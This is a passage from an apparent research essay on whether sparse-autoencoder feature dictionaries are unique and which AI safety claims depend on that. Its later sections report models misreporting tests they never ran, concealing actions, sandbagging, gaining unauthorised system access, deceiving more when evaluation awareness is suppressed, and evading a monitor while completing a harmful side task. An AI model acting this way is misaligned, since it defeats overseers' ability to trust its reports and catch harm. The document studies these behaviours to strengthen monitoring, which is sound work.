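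Another of their experiments is better evidence for near-ties. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, although it started with few unstable features. Several choices for the unstable part of a dictionary therefore seem to work about equally well, but one dictionary could still be slightly better than all the others.

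### Training that ends in the wrong place

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima. At a local optimum, no small change to the SAE lowers the loss, even if a very different SAE would do much better. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that such poor local optima exist and describe what they look like.

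Their simplest example has two true features that never occur together and an SAE that has two features but can use only one at a time. Suppose the encoder scores the SAE's first feature higher on both kinds of input. The second feature then never fires, and the best column for the first lies between the two true directions. If these directions are perpendicular and equally common, the SAE loses half of the squared length of every activation, whereas the ideal dictionary loses nothing. A slight change to the encoder does not change which feature scores higher, so the gradient provides no signal for bringing the second feature into use.

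Tang and colleagues prove that a local minimum of this kind exists for every way of merging true features that an encoder can produce. The proof applies in the limit where at most one true feature is active at a time, and it does not show how often training ends in such a minimum. Practitioners also add a loss term that revives features that have stopped firing. In Lim and colleagues' runs at k = 64, only 0.17% of features were dead, so dead features cannot explain why a third of the features failed to recur.

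Synthetic data can distinguish poor training from non-uniqueness because the researcher knows the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. With probability 1, such a dictionary has a spark of 101, so all codes with up to 50 features are unique. Three popular SAE types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally likely to fire, so the data contained the information that the other methods failed to extract.

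Song and colleagues ran a much smaller test, with 16 true features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. A TopK SAE reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true dictionary, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE trained with a sparsity penalty. In 8 dimensions, a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.7 with the nearest of 16 others, so the standard SAE may have done no better than chance.

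Lower reconstruction error does not always mean better features either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large synthetic benchmark whose features overlap, co-occur and form hierarchies. On it, SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder reconstructed the data better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features. Nelson and colleagues' multi-step encoder made codes far more repeatable on synthetic data but not on Pythia activations, so weak encoders are probably not the main reason SAEs trained on language models disagree.

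### The wrong sparsity or the wrong size

Agreement between seeds depends strongly on k. The table gives the share of features that recurred in at least 95% of other runs (Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2) or in both other runs (Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M).

| Study | k | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 32 | 62% |
| | 48 | 56% |
| | 64 | 52% |
| | 80 | 50% |
| Lim and colleagues | 64 | 64% |
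| | 128 | 56% |
| | 256 | 3% |

At k = 256, only about 16% of the features that fired were stable, so the roughly 69% that never fired do not explain the collapse. Lim and colleagues also tried a separate matching threshold for each k, which raised the share of matched features at k = 256 to at most 15%.

The runs probably disagree because k = 256 is large relative to the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's activations. With 512 dimensions, the spark is at most 513, and unique codes at k = 256 require it to exceed 512. Even 256 random columns would span half of the space and capture about half of an activation's squared length, and the best 256 out of 8192 capture much more. Many very different dictionaries should therefore reconstruct these activations well at k = 256. Those dictionaries do nearly tie, but this is weak evidence about whether a unique dictionary exists at a smaller k.

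Setting k too small also causes problems. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are exact combinations of at most K features from a well-conditioned dictionary, and all supports occur with sufficiently varied strengths, then no other well-conditioned dictionary can describe them with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer columns must use at least 2K active features on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common true features if k is right and the data meet further conditions.

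They tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on text embeddings from two models. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. About 70% of the columns in the SAEs with 4096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs of equal size trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their columns, whereas principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions in data, had a median overlap of 1%. These overlaps are hard to reconcile with the view that SAE features are arbitrary, although embeddings of whole texts may behave differently from activations on single tokens.

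Leask and colleagues found evidence that small SAEs miss features and that features can split. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a feature for the initial letter "a" became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. Some observed splitting may therefore come from setting k, the number of active features allowed, too low. Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that a small dictionary will miss features, even if a unique larger dictionary exists.

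Agreement between runs also depends on the number of columns. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 columns for 80 true features, its average match with the true dictionary was 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each run had found the true features but used its spare columns differently. With 80 columns for 800 true features, these figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so disagreement between runs could come from having too many columns or too few.

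### Too little data

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used a variant of TopK that applies the limit k on average across a batch, and the same test for shared features as Paulo and Belrose. The share of features that matched the reference was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have stopped changing.

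The experiment does not fully separate the effects of data and training time. Ghosh and colleagues say the number of training steps is fixed, but they also use each activation only once, in batches of 2048. Five million activations would then allow only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. Two of their three example pairs also occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, too little data or training is enough to produce large disagreements even with the same seed.

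More training reduces disagreement but does not seem to remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training on GPT-2 from one billion to ten billion tokens, the unstable share fell from about 10% to about 8% and levelled off. The Pythia SAE was trained on only 512 million tokens, so part of any disagreement there may well come from short training. The disagreement that remains at ten billion tokens is more likely to come from ties or traps, which comparing seeds cannot tell apart.

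### Why crowded features recur

Lim and colleagues also asked whether a single run is enough to predict which features will recur. Their best single predictor was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine between a feature's column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When they compared a stable feature with an unstable one, the stable feature was more crowded 82% of the time, but it fired more often only 61% of the time. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, because every run should have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region leaves room for different arrangements.

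Several controls support the finding. A crowded feature might match something in another dictionary merely because both dictionaries are dense in places. Lim and colleagues therefore rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence between the two. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance. They also checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90 between a stable feature and its match, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The median correlation with the best match was higher among the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than among the most isolated tenth (0.87). Using five seeds instead of three made crowding a slightly better predictor.

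Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run must devote many features, while isolated features may arise by chance from the initialisation. Gerasimov and colleagues' subspaces suggest another explanation, that a crowded region always contains some column close enough to pass the threshold, whether or not it is the same feature. The correlations between matched features are evidence against this. Crowded regions may instead be those with the most training data, since the SAEs in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments gave frequent groups of concepts a disproportionate number of columns. A feature's own firing rate adds almost nothing to the prediction, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the rate doesn't measure how much data the feature's neighbours receive.

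All the runs used the data in the same order, which may have made the results from different seeds more alike. Lim and colleagues also did not test whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output.

Lim and colleagues found that the features with the largest cosines with other features were the most reproducible. This fits poorly with treating low coherence as a sign of identifiability, since the coherence certificate and many recovery theorems require small cosines between columns. The two are compatible because small cosines are part of a sufficient condition on a whole dictionary, while Lim and colleagues compare features within one dictionary. But it would be a mistake to trust a feature more because it has no close neighbours, and a training penalty on overlap could discourage some of the most reproducible features.

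Crowding can still make codes ambiguous. Two columns with a cosine similarity of 0.9 can nearly replace each other, and two encoders of the same design may resolve such near-ties the same way. A high correlation between runs is therefore good evidence that the columns recur, but weaker evidence that the codes are unique.

### Is computation the main obstacle?

Even perfect optimisation would leave the question of whether the data are sufficient to determine the dictionary. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapt from Hillar and Sommer uses about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ codes for the Pythia dictionary, k·C(m, k) on each of the C(m, k) possible supports. Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the total to

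N = m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m,

which is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹.

They do this with only m supports. The 4096 features can be arranged in a circle, with every run of 40 neighbours forming one support. Each feature belongs to 40 supports and is the only feature they all share. The proof shows that if another dictionary reproduces the data, each of these supports spans the same space as a set of 40 columns in that dictionary. The intersections of these spaces then identify the columns one by one.

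Each support still needs an enormous number of codes because the competitor could spread them across C(m, k) supports of its own. By the pigeonhole principle, (k − 1)C(m, k) + 1 codes on one original support are enough to ensure that at least k of them fall on the same competing support, and those k codes determine the whole space. Almost all of these codes are needed only to rule out a competitor that spreads its codes as widely as possible. If the competitor used at most 3,200 different supports, about 512 million codes in total would be enough, the same as the number of tokens used to train the Pythia SAE. But they would have to fall on 4096 supports, with about 125,000 codes on each, and ordinary text probably seldom activates exactly the same 40 features twice.

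The theorem gives a sufficient number of codes, but far fewer can work. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 features, a TopK SAE recovered the dictionary well from 50,000 codes, while Hillar and Sommer's formula gives 940,800. Garfinkle and Hillar also report that in small simulations, the probability of success approached 1 with a small fraction of the number given by their theorem. These large numbers therefore do not show that the Pythia SAE had too little data.

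Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if a competing dictionary reproduces every noiseless activation to within ε, each of its columns lies within C₁ε of a true column, after reordering and rescaling. The uncertainty about the features thus grows only in proportion to the error. But the guarantee requires

ε < L₂/C₁,

where L₂ measures how well separated the closest pair of columns is, and C₁ depends on the supports and on how varied the codes are.

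For columns of length one, L₂ is at most 0.71. With the circular supports and activations of length one, C₁ is at least 41√40, or about 259, so ε must be below 0.0027. If two dictionaries each reconstruct the recorded activations to within η, their reconstructions can differ by up to 2η, so η must be below about 0.0014. The Pythia SAE's typical error is 0.41, about 300 times too large. A better arrangement of the supports would raise the limit, but the error would still be more than 40 times too large by the same formula. The true limit is probably far lower, because among the 10⁹⁸ codes that the theorem places on each support, some sets of 40 will be nearly dependent.

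The theorem does not need the spark condition, so the NP-hardness of checking that condition is not the main obstacle here. The theorem requires independent columns only on the union of any two supports in the chosen collection. One of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples has the columns e₁, …, e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Four of these columns are dependent, so codes with two features are not always unique. But if only neighbouring pairs in the circular order occur, no two pairs together contain all four dependent columns, and the data still determine the dictionary. For 4096 circular supports, there are about 8.4 million unions to check, which one computer could do.

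No efficient method can find the best dictionary for all data unless P = NP. But TopK SAEs and better encoders have recovered known features from several synthetic data sets, so worst-case hardness does not explain why other SAEs failed on the same data. With unlimited computing power, we could find the best dictionary for a language model with 4096 columns and k = 40, and check whether any other fits equally well. We still would not know whether 4096 and 40 are the right numbers, or whether the sixth of the squared length that the Pythia SAE misses is only noise.

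## Which safety claims need a unique dictionary, and how strong must the evidence be?

AI developers who examine a model's internals before release usually want to support a narrow claim, such as that the model behaved well for reasons other than recognising a safety test. They rarely need the best possible dictionary for this. The table sorts such claims by what they require.

| Safety claim | What it requires | Evidence that would do |
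|---|---|---|
| Changing this direction changes the model's behaviour | Only the direction itself | An intervention with controls |
| This feature means the same in another run or model version | Stability of that feature | A match in direction, firing pattern and effect |
| This monitor detects a concept | Known error rates | Tests on relevant inputs |
| No harmful feature is present or active | Completeness | Partial evidence only; no full test exists |

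Only the claim about absence concerns the dictionary as a whole, and a proof of uniqueness would not establish it.

### Directions that change behaviour

When researchers add or remove a direction in a model's activations, they should also try random directions of the same length, because any large disturbance may change what the model writes. The evidence is statistical because the effect has to hold over many prompts. But as with the refusal direction, researchers don't need a certificate for the dictionary.

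In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers on unrelated topics. They used an SAE to compare activations before and after this training and found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model's activations suppressed them.

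Anthropic has used interventions to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited internal representations of this awareness. They measured the effect in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations. In April 2026, a similar intervention on Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier Claude model, which Anthropic called moderately concerning. The result suggests that some of Opus 4.7's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them, regardless of how a dictionary divides that recognition into features.

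Non-uniqueness does matter for what an intervention removes. In the earlier example of cities and Paris, two dictionaries reconstruct every activation equally well, but the Paris column is along a₂ in the first and a₂ − 1.1a₁ in the second, where a₁ is the cities direction. The activation a₁ + a₂ can also be written as 2.1a₁ + (a₂ − 1.1a₁), so removing the Paris feature leaves a₁ with the first dictionary and 2.1a₁ with the second. The model may respond quite differently to these two removals, even though the features have the same label and fire on the same inputs. An intervention result therefore applies only to the exact direction tested, and researchers should repeat the test after retraining the SAE.

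If the claim is wrong, steering fails or has side effects. Tests of the steered model will reveal most of these problems, so the error does little harm unless a developer relies on steering as a safeguard without running those tests.

Finding a representation does not show how much it affects the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scored them for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a score of 6 or more, which means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.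 The objection seems right, because the judge's opinion that a state influenced a choice is a causal hypothesis, and suppressing the state would test it.

### Features that keep their meaning

The same scoring gave 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures show a trend only if the measurement works equally well on every model. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the earlier Mythos Preview's alignment assessment, gives about 29% for that model. This figure doesn't belong in the series because it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

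To support a comparison between models, a developer could run the measurement on transcripts with known answers from each model and compare the error rates. This evidence would be approximate and would not require every internal feature of one model to match a feature of the next.

SAE features raise the same issue. According to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of Mythos Preview, about two thirds of the way through the model, at a single stage of its later training. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anyone who applies these labels to a later version of the model assumes that the feature directions still have the same meanings.

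One way to check is to train a new SAE on the later version and look for matching features. This doesn't require the whole dictionary to be stable. A team that monitors 20 of the Pythia SAE's 4096 features needs matches only for those 20, and can choose them from the features that recur across seeds. A cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of a column's squared length unmatched, so the team should also compare the inputs that activate the features and the effects of removing them.

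Another way is to apply one dictionary to both versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o before and after the harmful training. This avoids the matching problem, but an old dictionary may have no column for something the model learned later. A rise in reconstruction error on the new version would be a crude warning sign of this.

If a feature's meaning changes and no one notices, a monitor labelled "deception" may respond to something else for months. The error could be serious, but rerunning the labelled examples after every update takes little work and would detect most such changes. An exact uniqueness certificate for the old or new dictionary would not replace that check.

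### Monitors with known error rates

A monitor can fail by missing the concept or by raising a false alarm. Researchers usually label an SAE feature by reading texts that activate it, which gives little information about misses. To measure misses directly, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write 10 similar ones and counted how many activated the feature.

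They applied this to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the generated texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. People compared the generated texts that failed to activate a feature with the original examples and rated 79% of those texts indistinguishable, so poor generated texts cannot explain most of the failures. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs.

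These results probably understate the problem for rare features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with too few examples. Ten texts per feature also give only a rough estimate of how often a feature misses. A feature that fires on all ten could still miss up to 26% of such texts, at 95% confidence. This precision is adequate for surveying many features but not for a safety monitor.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE features with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests of a different kind from the training examples. The probe, a single direction fitted to labelled activations, was almost perfect. A classifier based on one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A classifier based on about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar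 requests, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar kind. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, although it did not call them useless. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change of approach, in which the team would start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a proxy task, and prefer the simplest method that works to reverse-engineering the whole network. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one result of work in this style, a set of probes that detect misuse of Gemini models. Existing probe designs failed when inputs were much longer than those used in training, so the researchers developed new ones. Many different directions may separate the same labelled examples, so a probe is no more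 unique than an SAE feature. This matters little in practice if the probe's error rates hold on the inputs it will receive.

Anthropic's recent assessments have also moved towards tools without a feature dictionary. The company tried SAE features alongside other methods when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its Mythos Preview card in April describes monitoring internal activations on training transcripts. Anthropic flagged transcripts on which selected features were above their 99th percentile, grouped them and had people review the groups. A percentile threshold flags a fixed share of the data however much misconduct there is, so the number of flags is little evidence of how common misconduct was. The transcripts are better evidence, and they included two cases in which the model had explicitly concealed what it had done.

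By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for this part of the assessment. An NLA turns an activation into a short written explanation, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the text. Many texts could allow an equally good reconstruction, so the explanations are not unique. An NLA also has no dictionary, so there is no spark to compute.

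A Claude-based investigator used the NLA on transcripts that other monitors had flagged, looking for internal states the model had not expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. In one transcript, the model reported that one of two game strategies had won decisively in its test runs. The NLA's explanation of the activations was that the model had never run the test. The session had no tools for running code, which confirms that the report was false. But this doesn't prove that the model represented the report as false, because the NLA may have inferred that the test was never run from other information in the activation. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant misalignment concern.

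Other checks of the method are more systematic. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that during the Opus 4.6 audit, the NLA's measure of evaluation awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% on ordinary deployment transcripts. The measure also changed as expected when researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic.

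The 4% does little harm to a finding that 40% of transcripts show awareness. But a monitor with that false alarm rate, used to detect something that occurs in one transcript in 10,000, would raise about 400 false alarms for every true case. A probabilistic certificate is the right kind for a monitor, but the acceptable error depends on how common the concept is and how much harm a miss would do.

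Developers can also measure a monitor's error rates under attack. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 ordinary software tasks on Linux machines and told it to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, which was another Claude model that read the full transcript. An automated search looked for the instructions that made the model stealthiest. With the best instructions, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and about 13% with it. The search raised the success rate considerably for almost every model tested. The same kind of test would suit a monitor built from SAE features, although the monitor in this test read text rather than activations.

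### A million clean tests

Suppose a developer checks a monitor on a million independent, randomly chosen tokens and finds no failure. The 3/n bound puts the failure rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. If the model later processes 10¹² tokens, that rate still allows up to about 3 million failures.

The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure, the developer would need 3 × 10¹² tests with no failures, which is three times the number of tokens the model would process in use.

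The limit is looser still if the inputs in use differ from those in the test. If every kind of input is at most r times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of r. With r = 100, the limit rises to 300 million failures. The test gives no limit for kinds of input it did not include. A user who looks for failures can find one prompt that causes them and send it repeatedly, so the failure rate for that user may be close to 100%.

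The model itself could also make tests unrepresentative. If it took a harmful action once in 10 million opportunities, a test with a million opportunities would have about a 10% chance of catching it. In 10¹² opportunities, the action would occur about 100,000 times. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 can act rarely on purpose by instructing it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the prompt contained a random string or explained how to generate and use one, the model sometimes took the action, though less than 1% of the time. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. A 1% rate would have produced about 40 occurrences, so the model failed at the task, but later models may succeed.

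Real incidents can be even rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. A further scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

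Counting one transcript per incident, a random sample of a million from those 481 million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. The first scan found three in 141,000, about 2,500 times the overall rate, because it targeted places where incidents seemed likely. But it missed the fourth incident because a targeted search covers only the places someone thought to include.

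Whether 3 million possible failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one would do. They may be acceptable if each failure means that a person reads an unimportant transcript too late. If a single failure could let a model copy its own weights to an outside server, a limit of 3 in a million is far too weak on its own. A second safeguard can help a lot, because two independent monitors that each miss one case in a thousand would both miss only one in a million. But monitors built from the same activations may well miss the same cases.

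### The absence of harmful features

Even a dictionary's perfect performance on known concepts would not show that the model has no harmful feature, because such a feature might be missing from the dictionary and so go untested.

The Pythia SAE's reconstruction leaves out about 17% of each activation's squared length, so its 40 active features account for the other 83%. If those features were perpendicular and equally strong, each would contribute about 2.1%, and the missing 17% could hold roughly eight more of the same strength. Some of the missing part may be noise rather than unrecognised features, but we can't tell how much from the reconstruction error.

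In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat completeness as one of five conditions that a feature dictionary must meet, and measure it with proxies such as reconstruction accuracy. They point out that meeting all five conditions would not establish a feature's causal role, which also depends on how later layers use it. They also surveyed hundreds of SAEs and found that the features that contribute most to activations tend to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so their labels are the least reliable.

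A proof of uniqueness would not fill these gaps. The nine-feature dictionary of coloured shapes, for example, has unique codes but no feature for "red". A harmful behaviour might also come from a combination of features that look harmless individually, or from a computation spread over several layers. An exact certificate of absence would need a complete list of what the network represents and a correct judgement about each item. Nobody knows how to produce such a list or confirm that one is complete.

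Developers therefore state absence claims as likelihoods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It combines four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and the results of the alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". None of the four includes a claim that anyone has listed all of the model's features. The stated limitations include that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

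Combining the evidence is reasonable, but the strength of the conclusion depends on how independent the pieces of evidence are. For example, if a model recognised most tests, the record of earlier models and the new assessment could both look better than they should. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

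The same system card includes a narrower claim that a behaviour is absent, which sampling can test. To look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, Anthropic examined 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests. No transcript showed signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. If the grader would have recognised sandbagging, the 3/n bound limits its rate to about 0.6% and 1% of transcripts, respectively. Those limits are good enough here because a model would have to underperform on many questions to change its overall score, but they would be almost useless for an act that needs to happen only once to do its damage.

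### Is uniqueness a bare minimum?

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability, meaning that independent training runs nearly agree, a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses of SAEs, including steering and oversight. They argue that two runs that disagree cannot both have found the true features, so runs must agree before anyone can claim to have found them. This reasoning is sound for a whole dictionary but applies less clearly to individual features, because one feature may recur in every run even if many others do not.

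Song and colleagues give more practical reasons. If features change between training runs, other researchers cannot reproduce findings about them, and someone has to interpret the features again after each run. They also point out that when an SAE is trained on private data, an outside auditor cannot check the dictionary and its labels against that data, so it is useful to know that the same features appeared in several runs. They add that steering, removing unwanted knowledge and correcting bias all assume well-defined features. The Paris example supports them to the extent that two equally good features can have different effects when removed.

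Paulo and Belrose instead concluded from their comparison of seeds that an SAE's features are a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses. On this view, two dictionaries can both be useful, much as two probes can both detect harmful requests. Researchers in Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme similarly judge a method by how well it performs on a task.

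Conversely, a dictionary can be stable without being correct. On the coloured shapes, well-trained SAEs with one active feature per input should all find the nine compound features and agree perfectly, yet none would have a single feature that detects red. A researcher could still build a good detector by combining the three red features, and could confirm that it works by measuring its error rates.

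The disagreement therefore seems to be mainly about reuse. Nelson and colleagues and Song and colleagues are right that researchers should not transfer a label from one SAE to another without evidence that the feature is the same in both. But "bare minimum" is too strong for an intervention or a monitor if researchers have measured its performance directly. Agreement between runs is also not sufficient for oversight, since all the runs might leave out the same harmful feature.

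### A standard between testing and proof

Sampling cannot prove that something is absent, and exact proofs may be too long to write down. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a standard of evidence between the two. It starts from the idea that a very unlikely pattern should have an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by ARC's Eric Neyman, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

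A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits may have the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit should have about 2ⁿ exceptions to this property, because 2²ⁿ inputs end in n zeros and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. For n = 10, that is about 1,024 exceptions, and the chance of having none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit does have the property, its structure presumably explains why.

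The conjecture says that a fast algorithm V can check such explanations. V receives the circuit and a short string of advice, and must meet two conditions:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes V accept;
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The second condition is much weaker than what a proof requires. V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random circuits. Acceptance therefore does not certify that a particular circuit has the property, either exactly or with a bounded probability of error. The 1% refers to random circuits and gives no error rate for a circuit that someone designed or trained. An adversary might construct a circuit that V wrongly accepts.

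ARC posed the conjecture as an open problem. It would be hard to refute because a disproof would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. One offending input disproves P(C), so the property belongs to coNP. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with the property would have a short exact proof that V could check. V would also meet the second condition, because almost no random circuit has the property. The conjecture would then hold. Since P versus NP is still open, nobody has refuted the conjecture outright, although someone could still refute it under a further assumption.

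A proof of the conjecture would not directly certify feature dictionaries, because the conjecture concerns a single property of circuits. Code uniqueness is also the wrong kind of property for this approach, because random dictionaries almost surely have it, so its presence in a trained dictionary is not a coincidence that needs explaining. The approach would fit better if a trained dictionary had a much larger margin against near-witnesses than random dictionaries of the same shape. Something in the trained dictionary's structure should then account for the margin, and a version of the conjecture for matrices would imply that a short, checkable explanation exists. That explanation could still be hard to find.
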